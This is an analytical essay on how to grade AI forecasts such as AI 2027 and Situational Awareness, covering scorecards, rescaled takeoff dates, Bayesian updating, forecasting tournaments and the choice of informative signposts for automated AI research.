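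Readers found problems the authors had missed. One pointed out that companies now release new models soon after building them, whereas he had read *AI 2027* as describing a company that keeps its best model to itself for months. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Another asked why claims about the fictional model Agent-1 had received good grades when no real model yet had the task horizon that Agent-1 has on the team's graph. A third observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

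The authors published an unflattering overall grade of 65% when they could have published 84%, so they were not simply generous to themselves. They were also open about their worst result in August, on public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. A reader objected that the authors mostly hear from people interested in AI, and they accepted that others should trust the survey over their impressions. This kind of error is hard for authors to avoid, because they remember what they meant and notice the evidence that fits it.

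Authors can also judge their own forecasts too harshly. In the summer of 2026, Cotra concluded that AI had exceeded her prediction about mathematics papers, but when she reviewed the evidence for *Hurtling through 2026*, she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, recorded 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses for its ten forecasts from 2025. Its success rate is therefore 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full. The report advises readers to be suspicious of partial hits. It also publishes a reason for every grade and never edits a forecast's original wording, which lets other people regrade the forecasts but doesn't make the grader neutral.

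### When the grade depends on the reading

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. A 2026 scorecard, also called *Situational Awareness*, grades eight of the essay's predictions.

| Prediction | Grade in June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI outdoes college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
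| Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track (exceeded) |
| Open models fade and the US gains a lasting lead from its secrets | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
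| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The only "wrong" grade depends on how one reads Aschenbrenner. Open models, which anyone can download, had not faded, since they were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. But if he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, he was right. The scorecard uses the broader reading because his case for guarding AI secrets depends on it. A reader replied that the gap was still large enough to sustain an arms race. The scorecard's author also stated in advance what would change the grade from "wrong" to "open", such as a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

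The grade for knowledge work is less convincing. It relies partly on a score of about 83% on a benchmark, but the scorecard would change the grade to "wrong" if AI still can't do most entry-level tasks without a human correcting its work. A model could easily meet the first standard and fail the second, so the scorecard should have applied the stricter one from the start.

The grades can also go out of date quickly. In June the scorecard put AI revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's rough projection of $100 billion a year, citing a March evaluation by Jamie Harris whose highest figure was about $60 billion. In August The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion. If the companies are counted together, that and the figure Reuters reported for Anthropic add up to more than $100 billion.

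Anthropic's model Claude did the substantive analysis for Harris's evaluation, and Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds. Harris provided the prompts and framing. Claude also helped substantially with the research and drafting of the *Situational Awareness* scorecard, which relied partly on Harris's evaluation. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weak confirmation, especially since Anthropic is one of the companies whose progress they assess.

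An early test of AI grading gave poor results. The person who graded *What 2026 looks like* also had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the claims for 2022 and 2023. The model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from his by 0.75 on average, and it confidently graded a prediction about 2030. It couldn't search the web, though, and newer models should do better. Someone still has to check that the sources support the grade.

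### A sceptic's predictions for 2027

A forecast's grades mean more when someone with a different view has made predictions for the same period. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) made about twenty predictions for the end of 2027 because he thought the timeline in *AI 2027* was far too fast. He expects that AI will not by then be meaningfully improving itself, outperforming most programmers or substantially speeding up software projects. He also predicts that people will broadly accept that large language models have reached a plateau, and that the market for AI companions will at least double.

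He mainly argues that these models are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but bad at making new connections, which he calls deep thinking. He blames their design, in which information passes through a limited number of layers for each word and much of the intermediate work is lost before the next word. Several readers disputed the technical details. One explained that later layers can still use what earlier layers worked out for previous words. Kokotajlo thought that a model trained to reason in writing could compensate for such losses, though inefficiently.

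Most of Lunt's predictions can't settle his dispute with the *AI 2027* team. Lifland replied that he thought most of them were more likely than not to come true, because he had regarded *AI 2027* as a fast scenario. He disagreed on a few points, such as whether AI would still be unable to tell a new and funny joke. The larger disagreement was about later years. Kokotajlo expected a superhuman coder within about five years, while Lunt thought it would arrive at least a decade after 2027 and guessed 2050, though he called the guess almost worthless.

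Suppose Lunt gives a superhuman coder a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the team gives it 30%. If one arrives, the evidence favours the team by a factor of 15. If none does, the evidence favours Lunt by a factor of only 1.4, because he gave that result 98% and the team gave it 70%. That would be a modest success for the sceptic, although many people will probably treat it as decisive.

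Lunt's list also has some of the faults he finds in *AI 2027*. He gave no probabilities, and several of his predictions have no clear test. For example, he predicted that AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". AI has since proved dozens of obscure theorems, and it's unclear from his wording whether any of them is important enough to count.

### A checklist for a fair grading

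1. Save the forecast as published, including its graphs and notes, and grade that version. Report corrected versions separately.
2. List the claims before looking up what happened, and have a second person make a list independently. Include the claims that are hard to grade and mark them as such.
3. Set aside anything that was already true at publication, and score the rest for difficulty.
4. Choose a cutoff date for the evidence, and give no credit for being "on track" towards a date that hasn't arrived unless the forecast specified a milestone for now.
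5. Recruit at least two graders with no stake in the result. Publish their disagreements, and let the author reply without changing the grades.
6. Give the source and a one-line reason for each grade, along with the evidence that would change it.
7. Report the result with partial hits counted as zero, as half and as full hits.
8. Choose the main method of averaging before calculating anything, then show the alternatives and the result for each category.
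9. Keep old predictions in a running total when new ones replace them.
10. Compare the forecast with a simple trend and with a rival forecast from the same time, using only claims on which the two differ.
11. Disclose any use of AI, and have a person check every source it cites.

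## What the near-term grade says about the long-range part

A reader can use the grade on the near-term predictions to adjust the dates in the long-range scenario and to reassess how likely the scenario is to be right at all. Adjusting the dates takes only simple arithmetic. Reassessing the likelihood is harder, because it also depends on what people with other views of the future had expected for the same near-term period.

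### Moving the dates

The AI Futures Project says its method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. In *AI 2027* the takeoff lasts all of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 of the predicted pace, it would run from about 32 months (21/0.65) to 51 months (33/0.65) after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats this calculation for the team's other published estimates of the pace.

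| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 | 21 months |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 | 18 months |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |

The team expects the pace to slow because it thinks computing power for training and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly. To allow for this, it chose settings for its timelines model that produced the rescaled dates without any slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design, which would shorten the takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't simply adopt these dates, and Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2029 for full automation of coding, with takeoff about one year later.

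Dividing by the pace assumes that whatever has slowed progress so far will keep slowing it. At a pace of 0.65, the world had covered about six months of the scenario by the end of 2025, nine months after publication, so it was three months behind. If it was behind only because the scenario started from too advanced a position, the correction should be to add three months, and the takeoff would begin in April 2027, eight months earlier than the rescaled date. The team's estimate of how much AI speeds up research did start too high, but scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than predicted, so one multiplier can't correct both errors.

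Rescaling also assumes that the same events will happen in the same order. In the scenario, China nationalises AI research in mid-2026, about 14 months after publication. The team counted this as more of a miss in August 2026, but at 75% of the predicted pace it isn't due until the end of October. Waiting until then is somewhat reasonable, since Chinese leaders may be reacting to what AI can do, but one could excuse almost any late prediction in the same way.

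A larger problem is that the calculation gives a takeoff at any pace above zero. Even at a tenth of the predicted speed, it would give a takeoff from 2042 to 2052. The method allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", in which case nobody should rescale, but it has no test for whether this has happened. An author who plans to rescale should name in advance the events that would lead her to abandon the scenario.

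Whether progress is on schedule can depend on which of the team's models sets the schedule. In a central run of the team's April 2025 model, the task horizon for coding at 80% success reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In a version of the newer model that the team adjusted to match the scenario, it reaches about a year by then. A measured value of two months would be ahead of the first schedule and far behind the second. The team guesses that the evidence available at the end of 2026 won't be enough to tell whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

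### What a correct prediction is worth

Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. Let H be the claim that the far part is broadly right, and E the success of a near-term prediction. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose a reader gives the long-range part a 20% chance of being right. The near-term success was 70% likely if that part is right and 50% likely if some rival account is right. The success then raises her probability to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.40), or 26%. If the success was only 10% likely under the rival accounts, it raises her probability to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08), or 64%. The same success is much stronger evidence for the long-range part when the rival accounts made it unlikely.

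| Chance of success if the far part is right | If a rival is right | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |

The rivals usually include several views, and a correct near-term prediction can count against one while supporting another. The next table divides the 80% in the first example between two rivals. All the figures are invented.

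| Account of the future | Before | Chance it gave the success | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI automates its own research and takes off | 20% | 70% | 26% |
| AI keeps improving, with gradual effects | 60% | 65% | 72% |
| AI progress stalls | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The near-term success has almost ruled out a stall, but the probability of the gradual account rose by twice as many percentage points as that of a takeoff. Someone who had considered only a takeoff and a stall, and thought them equally likely, would now be 93% sure of a takeoff. Much of the public argument about *AI 2027* makes the same mistake of leaving out the gradual account, because the scenario's defenders and critics both treat continued progress as evidence for everything that follows in the story.

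Several successes that are each weak evidence can be stronger evidence together. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, and each success in the first example multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Four such successes raise the reader's belief to 49% if they are independent under each account. Seven predictions about computing power that all depend on the same data centres are not independent, so they provide little more evidence than one would.

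Disagreements about AI can be too wide for weak evidence to close. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% means multiplying her odds by about 208. That would take sixteen independent successful predictions if each multiplied her odds by 1.4, but only three if each multiplied them by 7.

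### Rivals who expect the same next few years

People who disagree about the long-range scenario often agree about the near-term predictions. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AI will take decades to reach human level. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards that level, so even a perfect forecast of the scores would not settle that disagreement.

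In the AI Digest survey for 2025, respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others. But the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference.

The clearest case is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen wrote it with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* had appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and think people will still outperform it in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, he, Larsen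 and Kapoor had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

Both camps thought AI might beat human experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything at least as well as people can, probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed. Their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

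If AI passes the benchmarks on schedule, both camps were right, so the result doesn't favor either one's long-range forecast. A mistake they share doesn't either. Both expected that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, which already looks doubtful now that AI agents have settled open questions in mathematics.

The two accounts start to differ once AI does AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will then accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be limited by a shortage of real-world data and other outside bottlenecks. They accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. The evidence that could decide between the two accounts therefore starts to appear at roughly the time the checkable part of *AI 2027* ends.

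Revenue may be a partial exception. *AI 2027* was nearly right about revenue in 2025, while the median respondent in the AI Digest survey, who had slightly older information, greatly underestimated it. But most of those respondents also expected powerful AI soon, so the comparison is better evidence about the authors' skill than about whether a takeoff will follow. Fast revenue growth is somewhat at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption, but how much it should count against them depends on the revenue they would have forecast.

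### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long run

Readers who try to avoid this problem by adopting the long-range view of the best near-term forecasters may find that those forecasters don't share one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters considered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The correlations between participants' accuracy on those 38 and their views of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

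The overall scores hide some large differences by subject. The next table gives the average probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
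| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by much more. On climate technology, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

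The AI results alone favour people who expected fast progress. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists in the same tournament were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about the long-run threat from AI. The results do not establish that the specialists' view of that threat deserves more trust. Someone can expect AI to win mathematics medals early and still think it will remain under human control, and none of the four outcomes tests that second belief.

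The lack of a correlation is weak evidence too. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If lasting skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16, which the tournament could easily have missed. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows with a mathematical model that even 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy. Many of the tournament's questions also concerned rare events or slow trends. Individual participants did no better than either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, so a good score didn't require much insight.

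### Choosing signposts that discriminate

Part of the problem is the questions themselves. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the tournament's short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to help predict. If both sides expect the same results in 2030, we can't use those results to tell who is right about 2100.

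An author can calculate how useful a signpost will be before anyone knows the answer. Let *p* be a reader's belief in the far part, *a* the chance of the signpost if the far part is right, and *b* its chance if a rival is right. Averaged over the two possible answers, the size of the change in her belief will be

2*p*(1 − *p*) × |*a* − *b*|.

A signpost's value as evidence is proportional to the difference between its probability under the long-range scenario and its probability under the rival account. If a reader gives the scenario a 20% chance, checking a signpost with probabilities of 70% under the scenario and 50% under the rival shifts her belief by about 6 percentage points on average. With probabilities of 70% and 10%, the average shift is about 19 points.

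Two groups' probabilities for a rare event usually differ by only a small gap, even when the event would be dramatic. In one tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the odds in favour of the experts' view grow ninefold. Both groups expect that he won't, and in that case the odds in favour of the superforecasters' view grow by only 9%.

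A single short-term question is rarely enough to show which long-range scenario is more plausible. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in Foreign Affairs in October 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock therefore propose joining scenarios to probabilistic forecasts. They call the view from scenarios too panoramic and the view from forecasts too narrow (quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction*, 2020). To connect the two, they use question clusters, which are groups of short-term questions that anyone can grade and whose answers together make one scenario more plausible than another.

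Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a simplified version at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They wrote three scenarios for 2025, broke each into the trends that should precede it, and chose statistics to represent each trend. A crowd of about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted the statistics. To measure each prediction's departure from trend, the researchers took its difference from a projection of past data and divided it by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For example, the crowd expected trade between the United States and China in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure from trend was 0.9.

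| Trend | Departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Military investment in AI research | 0.2 | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Falls | Rises | No prediction |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | Steady or falls | Rises | No prediction |

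The layout easily shows which trends distinguish between the scenarios. Tensions and military investment count against Virtually Integrated but can't separate the other two scenarios, whereas commercial investment can. Page and colleagues saw a close contest between those two. Yet the largest departure by far, in remote work, favours Virtually Integrated, and the table has no rule for weighing it against the other trends. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate a total for each scenario because it would magnify errors in the choice of statistics.

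A departure from trend also measures how surprising a number is, not how much more likely it is under one scenario than another. The method therefore needs the scenario writers' own probabilities for each statistic as well. CSET later reported encouraging early results, based on 16 resolved questions, on whether the crowd could foresee departures. These results test the crowd's forecasts but not the choice of signposts.

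In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose signposts. They asked experts to build trees of forecasting questions in which the answer to one changes the probability of the next, and measured how informative each question was. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a case study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. Its "ultimate question" was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The four most informative earlier indicators became pairs of questions on Metaculus, so that people could estimate the risk if each indicator happened and if it didn't.

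### A worked example on automated AI research

One long-range claim, for example, is that by the end of 2030 AI will have taken over AI research and made progress several times faster. The rival claim is that shortages of chips, experiments or real-world data will keep the gain small. An author needs checkable predictions for the end of 2028 on which the two claims differ.

Two candidate signposts come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. It recommends that governments revise their assumptions about slow timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The table uses invented probabilities to compare these with two other signposts for a reader who starts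 at 20%.

| Signpost by the end of 2028 | If AI makes research much faster | If bottlenecks hold | Belief if it happens | Belief if not | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI beats experts on all of today's coding benchmarks | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% | 3 points |
| AI completes multi-week software projects alone | 85% | 50% | 30% | 7% | 11 points |
| AI does over half of AI research | 80% | 35% | 36% | 7% | 14 points |
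| Algorithms improve twice as fast as in 2025 for a full year | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 16 points |

The benchmarks are the easiest to measure but the least useful. A probability tree that joins the last two rows is more informative, because the claim is about what automation causes. Suppose AI does over half of AI research. The chance that algorithms then improve twice as fast is 70% if the claim is right and 15% if bottlenecks hold.

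| Branch | Chance of reaching it | Belief in the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does most of the research, and algorithms improve twice as fast | 15% | 73% |
| AI does most of the research, but algorithms don't improve twice as fast | 29% | 17% |
| AI doesn't do most of the research | 56% | 7% |

News that AI was doing most of the research would raise the reader's belief from 20% to 36%. If no acceleration followed, her belief should fall to 17%, slightly below where it began. An author who lists only the first signpost will miss this drop and may present automation as confirming the whole story.

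When Redwood Research examined Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but the staff reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. Redwood Research therefore rejected the share of code as a measure. It wanted predictions that could be checked sooner, and that Anthropic should expect to come true but sceptics should not. One was that research engineers would work about five times as fast with AI by September 2026. Redwood Research itself expected them to work only about twice as fast by early 2027.

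Estimates of that speed-up differ so widely that a grader could call progress towards the checkpoint nearly complete or barely begun. Authors will often have to choose between a signpost that distinguishes between long-range scenarios and one they can measure, and paying for new measurements would be better than settling for another benchmark. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI companies standardise how they track the automation of their own research, though they expect competition to make companies reluctant to share the results.

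### Whether a good record transfers

The best reason to let a good near-term grade raise confidence in the long-range part is that the grade is evidence about the forecaster. Someone who got 2025 right probably understands what drives AI progress, and many of the same causes will still operate in 2029. Forecasting skill can also last. According to *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, superforecasters stayed accurate for two years across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, although they had been expected to fall back towards the average. Kokotajlo's record also suggests lasting skill, since his 2021 essay did well and the near-term part of *AI 2027* then did fairly well.

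For this argument to support the long-range part, the skill has to carry over to new subjects, to longer horizons and to a period when AI advances in a different way. Superforecasters, who earned that name largely on geopolitics, are a discouraging example on new subjects. Three years before AI reached gold-medal level in mathematics, they gave it a 2.3% chance. The evidence on longer horizons is mixed. Tetlock's nuclear specialists kept much of their advantage for 25 years, but forecasters of border changes lost most of theirs. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) adds that the rate at which accuracy fell in Tetlock's earlier study varied with the region, the period and the variable, so there is no standard discount for longer forecasts.

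There is no evidence about the last condition. Both of Kokotajlo's graded forecasts cover years in which people still directed AI research, and no one has yet graded a forecast of what happens once they no longer do.

Even if skill at near-term forecasting carried over perfectly to long-range questions, a reader still wouldn't know what to believe if skilled forecasters disagreed, as they did in both the tournament and the AI Digest survey. A reader who considers the long-range scenario more likely because Kokotajlo has a good record should also look for sceptics with equally good records and give their estimates the same weight.

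A reader can at least make explicit how much weight she gives a forecaster's record. Suppose she gives a takeoff by 2030 a 10% chance and a forecaster with a good record gives it 50%. If she gives his forecast a quarter of the weight, her estimate becomes 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50%, or 20%. The weight is a guess because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the field lacks resolved forecasts to check calibration against. It should also vary by claim. A forecaster who has been right about computing power deserves a good deal of weight on how many chips companies will have in 2028, and much less on what a superintelligence would want.
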